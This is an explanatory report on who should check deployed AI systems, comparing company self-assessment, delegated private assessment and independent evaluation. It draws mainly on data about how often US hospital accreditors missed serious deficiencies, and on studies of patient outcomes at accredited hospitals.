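# Self-Assessment and Independent Assurance for Deployed AI Systems

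## Who checks an AI system, and what makes a check independent

AI assurance means finding out whether an AI system does what its maker and its operator claim, and whether it causes harm they have not mentioned. The company that builds or runs the system can do this work itself. So can a private body, sometimes in place of a government inspector, or an evaluator who owes the company nothing. Companies mostly check their own systems today. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes a keynote by Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, in which she said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Lawmakers have begun to look for alternatives. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists four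 American states that passed laws in 2026 to license, pilot, require or at least study private assessors of AI. It is an open question whether company checks and private approvals can replace evaluation by someone with no tie to the company.

A hospital might use software to flag patients who are likely to get worse. The software reads each patient's chart, computes a risk score, and pages a nurse when the score passes a threshold. It can miss a patient who then deteriorates, or page so often that nurses stop answering.

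The vendor can test the tool on old charts of patients whose outcomes are known, and count the misses and false alarms. The hospital can repeat the test on its own patients. It can also pay an accreditor, a private body that inspects hospitals against a standard and approves those that pass. The accreditor's inspectors might check whether the hospital has a procedure for approving and monitoring such software. A university team with public money and a legal right to the charts can choose its own measure of failure, run the tool on patients from several hospitals and publish the result. Neither the vendor nor the hospital picked that team, and neither can end its funding.

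These checks can disagree without anybody lying. The vendor's old charts may come from hospitals unlike this one. The accreditor may find that the monitoring procedure is good without counting missed patients. The university team counts missed patients, but it may publish a year late, on a version the vendor has since replaced.

### The kinds of check

Self-assessment is a check by the organisation that builds or operates the system. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), a vocabulary shared by two international standards bodies, calls this first-party assessment. The check is still first-party if an outside consultant does it on the organisation's behalf and under its control. ISO/IEC calls checks by buyers and users second-party assessment, which would include a hospital's trial of a tool before buying it. Once the hospital has organised its night shifts around the tool, it has its own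 stake in a good result, so its tests belong with self-assessment.

Third-party assessment is a check by an outside body. ISO/IEC requires that body to be independent of the provider and to have no interest as a user, and defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition does not cover money, so a certifier can collect its whole fee from the company it certifies, know that the company may hire a rival next year, and still qualify, since nobody at the company gives it orders. According to a training slide from NIST, the US standards agency, third parties have no interest in the deal between buyer and seller but do have a financial interest in the assessment. Standards for certifiers are stricter. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, that a certifier's decision has to be impartial and free of commercial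 or financial pressure. Somebody still has to check whether certifiers meet that requirement.

Independent evaluation is a narrower term. It means a check by a body that has the access it needs and that the checked organisation cannot choose, or reward or punish for its findings. The definition includes access because an evaluator without data finds nothing, however free it is to act. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions: freedom to choose methods and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep doing so. One of its cases is a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents by national AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, prepared test data in Kiswahili, and appear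 as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model, so it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test but did not control the infrastructure it ran on achieved at most partial independence. This result partly follows from their definition of independence, and twelve projects is a small sample. Still, it is a useful warning that being named on a report is poor evidence that a team could have done the work alone.

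In delegated assurance, a public authority lets a private body, or the firm itself, carry out a check in the authority's place. The term describes the check's legal standing, whoever performs it. In the United States, for example, makers of radio transmitters must get certification from private bodies approved by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The law can also treat a private approval as equal to the government's own. Under "deemed status", an American hospital approved by a recognised accreditor counts as meeting federal requirements.

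"Accreditation" has different meanings in different fields. In health care it means that the hospital itself has passed an inspection, while in product testing it means approving the certifier or laboratory that will then approve products. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies provide a first-party attestation that they follow the standard for accreditation bodies. The product-testing chain therefore ends in a self-assessment, which in some systems peers from similar bodies also review.

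### Capture and back-checks

A checker that starts out honest and competent can still drift towards the interests of the firms it checks. This is usually called capture, and it happens mainly through fees, side business, shared staff and dependence on those firms for information.

Fees are an obvious threat to an assessor's independence. When a company chooses and pays its assessor, an assessor who wants next year's contract has a reason to go easy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It recommends paying auditors the same whatever they find, but adds that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favorable report. Independence rules in other fields typically treat fees as a concern when one client supplies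 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual total. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor would struggle to stay below that threshold. Many AI assessors are also small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out, and losing one client hurts a small firm more.

Side business means consulting or other services that the assessor sells to a client it also inspects. A harsh finding could then lose the assessor that income, and in the worst case the inspector is judging advice from their own colleagues. Shared staff affects independence more slowly, as people move, or hope to move, between the assessor and the companies it assesses. In AI this problem overlaps with share ownership, because many of the experts who could audit a frontier developer own equity in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding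 direct equity in the company they audit. They also favour cooling-off periods between jobs on the two sides, but acknowledge that long ones may be too restrictive in a field with so few experts. A bill in the New York State Legislature would let a state office bar people who leave accredited verifiers from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time.

An assessor that takes no money from a developer, such as a charity that refuses all fees, can still depend on it for information. Frontier developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and hold most of the bargaining power over terms, so an assessor may feel pressure to leave out a finding that could lose it access to the next model. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an essay by Buck of the research group Redwood, a reader compared the assessor to a child whose sibling will stop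 confiding in them if they tell their parents even once. Buck agreed that this was concerning but said Redwood mostly escapes the problem, because losing official relations with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. Dependence therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and an assessor with plenty of other work is less exposed to this pressure than one that exists to test unreleased models.

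Nobody can observe capture directly, but an authority can send a second inspector to the same site and compare the two reports, which is called a back-check. If the second inspector finds a serious fault that is absent from the first report, the first inspector may have missed it or kept quiet about it, or the fault may have appeared between the visits. The second visit therefore has to follow quickly. A single mismatch proves little, but a large sample gives a mismatch rate, which American hospital regulators publish as the "disparity rate". The rate alone does not explain why inspectors miss things. To find out, somebody has to change the suspected cause, such as who pays the inspector, and see whether the rate changes.

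It should be easier to repeat a check on software than on a hospital, because a second tester can run the same version on the same data if the first tester recorded the version, settings and method. Brundage and colleagues call for records detailed enough for another auditor to reproduce the work, and for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Routine follow-up testing is different from repeating an audit. For example, the FCC requires its private certifiers to test samples of radio equipment and report every year. This can catch a bad product, but the certifiers are checking products they approved themselves.

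### The case for self-assessment

A company's own engineers know where a system is weak, hold the data and logs, and can run a new test the same afternoon. Outsiders often lack enough access to judge the risk at all, as Brundage and colleagues concede while arguing for outside audits. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, therefore gives outsiders a supporting role. They can use a different method to test the company's safety conclusions, or provide expertise and staff when the internal team lacks them. Buck, who does not speak for the companies, also thinks that in the period of greatest risk third parties should generate only a fairly small share of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest.

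Speed and cost also favor in-house checks. AI products change constantly, so an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, whereas an in-house team can retest every update. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that even the lightest of their four proposed "AI Assurance Levels" would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement, which is too much to spend on a program that sorts the hospital's post.

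A maker also has its own reasons to check its product carefully, because selling a faulty one can lead to lawsuits, fines, a recall and the loss of customers. American policy relies on this incentive. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's declaration (the maker's own written statement that its product conforms) generally suits cases where the consequences of a fault are mild, where the penalties for selling faulty products are adequate, or where there is an effective way to remove them from the market. In a companion guide, *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (2018), they suggest that agencies ask whether product liability is really a deterrent and whether the industry has a documented history of meeting the requirements. Kalkar and colleagues want more independent assessment but accept that internal testing is sometimes enough. For example, if one customer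 uses an AI model to draft emails and another uses the same model to screen job applicants, an outside check may be needed only for the screening.

These arguments are reasonable, but they fit the patient-alert tool poorly. A recall doesn't help a patient the tool has already missed. Liability deters only if somebody notices the failure, and on the chart, a patient who got worse without an alert looks much like any other patient who got worse. Unless someone goes back and counts these cases, nobody will have the evidence to sue.

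### The case for delegation

Public inspectors are scarce, and Carnahan and Phelps advise agencies to consider whether they have the lasting resources and a genuine need to do the checking themselves, or whether private organisations could do it while the agency manages and oversees the programme. The federal policy they cite states that private assessment, "when properly conducted", saves resources and improves health and safety. Private organisations can also extend the reach of checking. For example, the Energy Star label for efficient appliances relies on private certifiers to evaluate products and do extra checks on the market.

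Frontier AI mainly lacks specialists. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping them, and even more trouble keeping up with new kinds of model. They estimate that the dedicated workforce for frontier safety evaluation, public and private, is probably a few hundred people. Private auditors could draw on law firms, accountants and security testers as well. Dividing the work among institutions would also keep any one of them from holding too much power over AI oversight.

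Brundage and colleagues support private inspection only if governments set minimum rules for auditors, supervise them and penalise negligent audits. The record of unsupervised private inspection therefore does not refute their proposal. Several of the paper's many co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and Kalkar and colleagues come from organisations with a similar interest in outside evaluation. That is no reason to dismiss either paper, but neither group is a neutral judge of how much outside checking there should be.

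### What a substitute has to do

A check by the company itself or by an accreditor can replace independent evaluation if it finds and reports the problems an independent evaluator would find, and if the report leads the company to fix them.

Back-checks compare an accreditor's findings with those of independent evaluators, who don't have to be perfect. In AI they certainly are not, since it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). An accreditor that misses a fault has not failed as a substitute for an independent evaluator if any competent outsider would also have missed it.

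Reporting is separate, because a company can know about a fault and not disclose it. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier developers largely decide what becomes public about evaluations of their models. Outside assessors can also withhold information. Buck distinguishes reports that state the facts behind their conclusion from reports that amount to "based on private facts, things look ok". With the second kind, readers can rely only on their trust in the assessor, so doubts about fees or access matter more.

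Self-assessment has an advantage in repair because the people who find a fault can often fix it. Outside checks can also lead to repairs. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But an outside check may also change nothing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A certificate would have this effect if it reassured buyers while the fault remained.

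Hardly anyone has back-checked the work of AI assessors, and the bodies that might do it are only now forming. Most of the evidence on these three tests therefore has to come from older industries such as hospitals, aircraft, factories and medical devices. Governments and researchers have rechecked the checkers' work in these industries, in some cases for decades, and can compare certificates with outcomes such as deaths, crashes and pollution readings. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a hospital, can change overnight through a software update. AI assessors also have few agreed standards, while hospital inspectors work from a long list of written requirements. However, a tester can rerun software exactly, which an inspector cannot do with a hospital ward.

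## How US hospital accreditors were checked, and what they missed

Since 1972, US law has required the federal government to check the work of the country's largest hospital accreditor, the Joint Commission, and report the results to Congress. Hospitals pay the Commission, a private non-profit organisation, to inspect them, and its approval gives them access to federal money. It has recently added an AI certification to its services, as Olsen reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026). The federal checks show how often the Commission's inspectors missed serious faults that a government team found within weeks.

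### How deemed status works

Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety requirements. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it wrote into the law that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission counted as meeting those requirements. The law also barred officials from setting hospital standards higher than the Commission's own, according to *Medicare* (2004), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 1972 Congress lifted that bar and ordered the back-checks, but the Commission kept its place in the law. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, could criticise the Commission's hospital program but could not put it on probation or withdraw its authority, as it could with other accreditors. A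 2008 law ended this special status, and CMS approved the Commission's hospital program for the first time in July 2010.

A hospital that wants Medicare payment can now choose inspection by its state's agency or by a private accreditor that CMS has approved. If it chooses an accreditor, a team arrives unannounced at least once every three years. The inspectors watch staff treat patients, read medical records, tour the building and check qualifications. They compare what they see with the accreditor's standards, which must be at least as strict as Medicare's "conditions". Each condition covers an area such as nursing, infection control or the physical building. If the hospital breaks one part of a condition, the inspectors normally record a lesser fault. Failing the whole condition is a serious deficiency, which CMS defines as one that substantially limits the hospital's capacity to give adequate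 care or harms patients' health and safety.

An accreditor must reject a new applicant with a serious deficiency. The hospital then writes a plan of correction, fixes the faults and has another inspection. Outright refusals are rare among hospitals overall. Of the 1,524 that the Joint Commission inspected in 2003, 1,191 received accreditation with a list of required improvements, 13 received conditional accreditation, and none received even a preliminary denial.

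Once a hospital has deemed status, state inspectors stop making routine visits. They return to investigate complaints or when CMS picks the hospital for a back-check. In a back-check, a state team does a full inspection within 60 days of the accreditor's, without knowing what the accreditor found. If the state team reports a serious deficiency, CMS removes the hospital's deemed status, and the state supervises the hospital until it complies. A hospital that doesn't comply in time can no longer participate in Medicare.

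Most hospitals qualify for Medicare through private accreditation. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) reports that 3,503 of 4,272 hospitals, or 82 percent, were deemed in fiscal 2021. The Joint Commission accredited 2,922 hospitals. That year it reported 913 hospital inspections, four denials and 59 voluntary withdrawals.

The low number of denials is hard to interpret. The pandemic had left accreditors 602 hospital inspections behind schedule, and the figures don't show whether hospitals withdrew because they had closed, changed accreditor or expected a bad result. CMS also found that accreditors sometimes classed a fault as minor when their own inspectors' notes described a serious one, which would keep denials down. DNV, a smaller accreditor, denied accreditation to 13 hospitals after 167 inspections, but 42 of those inspections were first inspections, in which a serious deficiency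 must lead to a denial, compared with 35 of the Joint Commission's 913.

### What the state inspectors found

GAO studied 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission that state teams re-inspected in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The state teams found serious deficiencies in 157 of them. The Commission had missed serious deficiencies in 123 of those hospitals, or 78 percent. The state teams found 241 serious deficiencies in total, and the Commission had missed 167 of them, or 69 percent. The hospitals met about 98 percent of the roughly 11,000 conditions the state teams checked.

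Some of the missed faults could have hurt patients directly. At a Texas hospital, the Commission missed failures to prepare and give drugs as the law requires, and poor supervision of nurses who were not on the hospital's staff. At an Alabama hospital, it missed exits without emergency lighting and a fire alarm system that had not received its yearly inspection.

The figures CMS published in September 2025 cover all four hospital accreditors, though most of the back-checks were at Joint Commission hospitals. In fiscal 2019, state teams made 99 back-checks and found serious deficiencies in 48 hospitals. The accreditor had missed at least one serious deficiency in 42 of the 48. In fiscal 2020, the teams completed 40 back-checks before CMS suspended the checks in March because of the pandemic. The teams found serious deficiencies in 19 hospitals, and the accreditors had missed at least one in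 18 of them. There were no back-checks in fiscal 2021.

### Disparity rate and miss rate

CMS summarises these results as a disparity rate, which is the number of hospitals where an accreditor missed a serious deficiency divided by the number in the sample. For fiscal 2019 that is 42 ÷ 99, or 42 percent. This understates how often accreditors miss serious deficiencies, because in 51 of the 99 hospitals the state team found none for them to miss. Among the other 48, the miss rate is 42 ÷ 48, or 88 percent.

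The two rates are related by a simple formula:

*disparity rate = share of hospitals with a serious deficiency × miss rate*

For fiscal 2019, 48 percent times 88 percent gives 42 percent. The disparity rate therefore falls when hospitals improve, even if the accreditor gets no better at finding serious deficiencies. GAO illustrated this with two imaginary samples of 200 hospitals, in both of which the accreditor misses 70 percent of the hospitals with serious deficiencies. In the first, state teams find 100 such hospitals and the accreditor finds 30 of them, so the disparity rate is 70 ÷ 200, or 35 percent. In the second, state teams find 50 and the accreditor finds 15, so the rate is 35 ÷ 200, or about 18 percent.

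The real figures show a similar pattern. In fiscal 2019, state teams also back-checked 84 home health agencies, which send nurses to patients' homes. Serious deficiencies are rarer at these agencies, partly because they have no building to inspect. State teams found them at 8 agencies, and the accreditors had missed them at 7 of those. The disparity rate was 8 percent, a fifth of the hospital figure, but the miss rate was 88 percent, the same as for hospitals.

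| Back-checks | Number | With a serious deficiency | Missed by the accreditor | Disparity rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission hospitals, fiscal 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 25% | 78% |
| All accredited hospitals, fiscal 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Joint Commission hospitals, fiscal 2019 | 88 | 43 | 37 | 42% | 86% |
| All accredited hospitals, fiscal 2020 | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% | 95% |
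| Joint Commission hospitals, fiscal 2020 | 26 | 11 | 10 | 38% | 91% |
| Home health agencies, fiscal 2019 | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Between fiscal 2019 and 2020 the Joint Commission's disparity rate improved from 42 to 38 percent, while its miss rate got slightly worse. The same formula explains much of the longer rise in its disparity rate, from 25 percent in 2000–2002 to 42 percent in 2019, because state teams found serious deficiencies in 49 percent of its hospitals in 2019, compared with 31 percent in the earlier period. Hospitals may have got worse, or state inspectors may have become stricter.

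The choice of rate mattered because, under the rules in force in 2004, a disparity rate of 20 percent or more triggered a review of an accreditor's authority. A CMS official told GAO that the agency had no empirical basis for the 20 percent figure and chose it because it thought Congress would find it acceptable. In a sample of 79 hospitals, an accreditor could miss the serious deficiencies in all 14 hospitals that had them and still pass, with a rate of 18 percent. The Joint Commission exceeded the threshold in each of the three years GAO studied, but its special position protected it.

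CMS has had the power to act against the Commission's hospital program since 2010, but has been reluctant to use such powers against any accreditor. From fiscal 2011 to 2021, it fully approved 43 renewal applications across all facility types, denied none, and gave none conditional approval.

### How reliable the figures are

The samples are small. If the 48 faulty hospitals of fiscal 2019 were a random draw, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 75 to 94 percent. The apparent rise to 95 percent the next year, based on 19 hospitals, therefore means little. The selection was also not fully random, at least in the older data, where GAO found that a hospital's chance of selection depended on its state and the month of its inspection. In fiscal 2002 CMS sampled 235 hospitals but got only 112 usable back-checks. GAO therefore declined to apply its percentages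 to all accredited hospitals.

State inspectors also differ among themselves. Between 2000 and 2002, those in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of their back-checks. Those in Florida and New York found them in fewer than 10 percent, and Louisiana's found none, though each of these states made at least 15 back-checks. The Joint Commission objected that state inspectors interpret the requirements differently and have their own biases, and these differences support the objection. But lenient state inspectors also make the accreditor's record look better, because a fault that both teams overlook isn't counted as one the accreditor missed.

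CMS assumes that a serious deficiency was already present when the accreditor visited, up to 60 days earlier. That is a safe assumption for an exit built without emergency lighting, but a lapse in nursing supervision could be new. In the period GAO studied, two CMS specialists judged each case and considered whether the deficiency had probably existed at the accreditor's visit. CMS then met the Joint Commission to discuss disputed findings. The specialists had no written protocol, so another pair might have decided some cases differently.

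Repairs may distort the miss rate more. Hospitals fix some of the deficiencies an accreditor reports before the state team arrives, so the state team doesn't count them. Suppose 100 hospitals have a serious deficiency, the accreditor finds it in 60, and 50 of those fix it before the state team arrives. The state team then finds 50 deficient hospitals, including 40 that the accreditor missed. The miss rate is 80 percent, although the accreditor missed only 40 percent of the original deficiencies. The Joint Commission complained that GAO had given too little recognition to deficiencies that the Commission had found and hospitals had then corrected, which is a fair criticism of the 78 percent figure. GAO answered that it had deliberately looked only at what the Commission missed, because those cases show why the government needs to oversee the Commission.

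The disparity rate does not have this problem. In fiscal 2019, 42 of 99 hospitals had a serious deficiency after an accreditation inspection in which the accreditor recorded nothing comparable, and repairs at other hospitals cannot change that number. The disparity rate is the better guide to how many hospitals the system wrongly passes, while the miss rate is better for judging how well inspectors detect faults, though it probably overstates their failures.

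CMS counts a miss even when an accreditor matches two of a hospital's three serious deficiencies. Under this rule, the Joint Commission had a disparity rate of 100 percent for psychiatric hospitals in fiscal 2020, based on five back-checks, although it had some matching findings at all five. But CMS accepts a match even if the accreditor recorded the problem only as a lesser fault, so the misses are more than disagreements about severity. GAO's older count seems to have given credit for partial matches, so some of the rise in the Commission's hospital miss rate, from 78 to 86 percent, may come from stricter counting.

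Fire safety and other building faults made up 87 of the 167 deficiencies that the Joint Commission missed in GAO's sample. It missed 81 percent of the building deficiencies, but also 60 percent of those that concerned patient care, such as infection control and pharmacy services. In fiscal 2019, 31 percent of its back-checks found a missed deficiency outside the building category, and 23 percent found a missed building deficiency. In the shortened 2020 sample, these shares were 8 percent (2 of 26 hospitals) and 35 percent. The 2019 figures are therefore still worrying for someone who cares only about bedside care, but the 2020 figures are much less so.

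The Commission probably missed some building problems because of how it checked fire safety. State agencies generally inspect fire safety separately, while the Commission relied partly on hospitals' own assessments. From 1995, accredited hospitals checked themselves against the fire code and drew up correction plans for the Commission to approve. If a hospital was keeping to its plan, the Commission's inspectors recorded no outstanding fire-safety faults. In 2002, CMS recommended that hospitals use qualified people, such as fire marshals and architects, for these self-assessments. The Commission replied that its more general requirement was sufficient, and CMS had no power to insist.

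More than twenty years later, the Joint Commission was still changing its fire-safety inspections. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025) lists changes that the Commission made to its procedures before CMS renewed its approval. They include complete inspections of smoke and fire barriers, and qualified fire-safety inspectors at every location that the certification covers.

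The Joint Commission also argued, and GAO agreed, that good inspection means finding the faults that would lead to poor results for patients and getting them fixed, rather than counting deficiencies. A missing fire extinguisher inspection record and an unsterilised surgical instrument can each contribute to a serious deficiency, but they don't carry the same risk. Only studies of patient outcomes can show whether accreditation makes hospitals safer.

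### From repeat inspections to observation

CMS has since moved away from inspecting hospitals a second time, and describes the back-checks of fiscal 2019 and 2020 as the last traditional ones. In 2018 it began a pilot in which state inspectors accompanied the accreditor's team and scored its skill, knowledge and performance on a worksheet. CMS made 30 of these observations in fiscal 2019, paused the pilot in August 2019 and resumed it in fiscal 2024.

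Observation avoids the 60-day assumption, because both teams see the hospital on the same day. It can also show why a fault goes unrecorded, for example because an inspector skips a room or sees the problem and calls it minor. And it spares the hospital a second full inspection.

However, observation cannot measure what accreditors miss when nobody is watching. Inspectors may take more care when an observer is with them, as GAO found in 1999 when federal staff accompanied state inspectors to nursing homes. In 2004 it raised the same concern about the Joint Commission's trial of a new inspection method, in which someone from head office had accompanied every inspector. An observer who follows the team also sees only the wards the team enters and has no separate list of the hospital's faults, so there is no way to calculate a miss rate.

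In the pilot, CMS used the worksheet scores for its disparity reporting, so a future "disparity rate" could measure something quite different from the old one. CMS's proposed rule *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2024) would at least separate an "outcome disparity rate" from a "process disparity rate". It would also add a new type of validation to the existing ones, so repeat inspections could continue.

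CMS also scored accreditors' performance, but the scores measured paperwork, such as how promptly an accreditor told facilities their results and whether its database agreed with its letters. The measures that CMS retired in fiscal 2020 had average scores of 85 to 99 percent in the preceding years, and CMS dropped them because accreditors did so consistently well. It acknowledged that year that its measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors inspect. During the same period, back-checks found that accreditors had missed serious deficiencies in more than four out of ten hospitals.

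### Fees, consulting and the board

A hospital that dislikes an accreditor's findings can take its fees to a competitor or turn to the state's inspectors. Hospitals also have a strong influence on how the Joint Commission is run. In 2004 the American Hospital Association chose seven of the Commission's 29 board members, and the American Medical Association chose another seven. In September 2017 Stephanie Armour reported in the Wall Street Journal that 20 of the 32 board members were executives at health systems the Commission accredits, or worked at those systems' parent organisations. Armour also reported that hospitals had kept the Commission's accreditation after serious problems emerged.

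An accreditor that keeps a faulty hospital accredited is not necessarily showing favouritism, since part of its job is to get faults corrected, and closing a hospital can hurt patients too. But CMS later proposed that accreditors be required to revoke a hospital's accreditation within five business days of hearing that CMS had expelled it from Medicare. The proposal suggests that accreditors did not always do this already, and that a hospital could be far out of compliance and still be accredited.

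Some accreditors also sell consulting to the hospitals they inspect. A typical service is a mock inspection with a written report on what the hospital should fix before the real inspection. Several commenters told CMS they feared that an accreditor might overlook faults at a client hospital to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more advice.

During the 2025 renewal, one commenter complained that the Joint Commission sells training materials and interpretations of its standards by subscription through an affiliate, Joint Commission Resources. CMS replied that it had reviewed the Commission's conflict-of-interest policies, and it approved the Commission until July 2030.

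CMS had asked the public about accreditors' consulting in December 2018, after the Journal's investigation, and received about 128 comments. Roughly half, mainly from accreditors and hospitals that use their consulting, saw no conflict of interest. They said the advice improves care, accreditors know the requirements better than anyone, and the income is small. Many also said CMS already had a firewall policy separating consulting from inspection, but CMS pointed out that it had no such policy. CMS agreed that consulting can help hospitals, but noted that independent consultants offer the same help without deciding whether the client passes.

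Some individual inspectors also had conflicts of interest. CMS had recently found two cases in which an inspector worked for a facility that their own accreditor was accrediting. In one, the inspector held an administrative job at a rehabilitation facility, and the accreditor had not told CMS.

This evidence shows that accreditors have reasons to be lenient, but not that leniency caused the misses. In 2018, CMS still treated the link between consulting and favourable treatment as a hypothesis, and asked commenters what information would prove or refute it. The back-check figures can't show whether leniency was the cause, because all the accreditors in them charge the facilities they inspect. State inspectors take no fees from accredited hospitals, yet they also seem to miss a lot in some states.

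Accreditors may also have missed faults without favouring their clients. The Joint Commission announced its hospital inspections in advance until at least 2005, and some accreditors were still giving up to an hour's notice when CMS wrote its 2024 proposal. An honest inspector will find fewer faults in a hospital that has had time to prepare. Accreditors' reliance on hospitals' own fire-safety assessments could also have led them to miss faults.

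### The rule on conflicts of interest

A rule CMS proposed in February 2024 would bar accreditors from selling consulting to a hospital before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a scheduled renewal inspection, or in response to a complaint about the hospital. Since inspections can be three years apart, this would still leave about two years of each cycle open for consulting. Accreditors would have to report their consulting work to CMS and face penalties for breaking the limits. They would also have to keep owners and staff away from inspections of any facility where those people had held a job or other interest within the past two years. An accreditor with worrying disparity results would have to submit a public plan of correction for its own work.

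CMS issued the final rule on June 12, 2026, and published it four days later as *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026). The rule restricts certain consulting services, requires more training for inspectors and strengthens the requirements for validating their work, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Final Rule to Strengthen Oversight of Health Care Accrediting Organizations*. Slater (2026), in *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards*, reports that CMS cited conflicts of interest from consulting and advance notice of inspections as reasons for acting. The rule applies to nine accreditors, including the Joint Commission.

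The new limits do not take effect until June 16, 2027, and CMS took comments on the rule until August 17, 2026 (HFM Magazine, 2026). Some accreditors had begun to change their processes before the rule came out, according to a news summary posted by AAAHC, itself an accreditor. The proposal covered side business and the outside interests of staff, and asked for comments on whether board members' ties to hospitals are a conflict. Under its main provisions, hospitals would still choose their accreditor and pay its fee.

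## Whether accredited hospitals have better patient outcomes

In fiscal 2019 accreditors missed serious deficiencies at 42 of the 99 hospitals that state teams rechecked, but not every deficiency harms patients. Researchers have therefore also compared deaths, readmissions and patient ratings at hospitals with and without accreditation. Their studies often don't separate three questions. The first is whether private accreditors get better results than government inspectors, which matters to a government that wants to delegate inspection. The second is whether accreditation is better than no inspection, which matters in a country that has none. The third is whether accredited hospitals are usually better, whatever the reason, which is all a patient choosing a hospital needs to know.

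### Accreditation compared with state inspection

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead (*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, 2018). They used Medicare records of about 4.2 million admissions in 2014 for 15 common medical conditions, such as pneumonia, and six types of surgery. They counted deaths within 30 days of admission and unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge. They also used hospitals' one-to-five-star ratings from a national survey of discharged patients.

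| Outcome, after risk adjustment | Accredited | State-inspected | P value | Significant by the study's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 | No |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 | No |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | under 0.001 | Yes |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 | No |
| Patient experience, stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | under 0.001 | Yes |

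The P value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this wide if the two groups were really alike. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. Lam and colleagues had four main results, each with a chance of a false alarm, so they divided 0.05 by four and required a P value below 0.0125. The gap in medical deaths did not meet that threshold, but two other differences did. Accredited hospitals had fewer readmissions, while patients reported better experiences at state-inspected hospitals.

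The paper's conclusion that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality is a little too strong. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in medical mortality runs from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, which suggests a small advantage for accredited hospitals. A stricter significance threshold sensibly guards against false positives, but a result that misses it doesn't show that the groups are equal.

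In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column in the American College of Surgeons' bulletin, Pellegrini (2019) estimated that there were 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions among Joint Commission patients. These figures come from multiplying about three million medical admissions by the gaps of 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but Pellegrini attributes the whole gap to accreditation. He also ignores the uncertainty in the estimate of deaths, which ranges from 3,000 to 24,000 when calculated from the ends of the confidence interval.

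Pellegrini's main objection is that the two groups of hospitals are too different to compare. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93 percent had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34 percent of the Joint Commission's. The Joint Commission's group included 216 major teaching hospitals, and the state-inspected group had none. Big hospitals, especially teaching hospitals, treat the sickest patients, so more of their patients die even if the care is excellent. Porter's *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* reports that the Joint Commission made the same argument in a formal reply by two of its executives, David Baker and Mark Chassin.

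Lam and colleagues adjusted for these differences. Their statistical model controlled for each hospital's size, teaching status, ownership and location, and for patients' age, sex, other illnesses and eligibility for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In effect, it compared hospitals within the same region.

Adjusting for size works only if both groups contain hospitals of similar size. The study included 1,216 accredited and 987 state-inspected hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, so Pellegrini overstates the problem in calling a valid comparison impossible. But it included 446 accredited and only four state-inspected hospitals with 400 beds or more, so it provides almost no evidence about whether accreditation helps a large city hospital.

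The objection is stronger for surgery. Baker and Chassin pointed out that hip replacements made up more than 80 percent of surgical cases at the state-inspected hospitals, where surgeons rarely do heart bypasses or lung operations. About 0.5 percent of hip replacement patients died in either group. The identical surgical death rates are therefore weak evidence about riskier operations.

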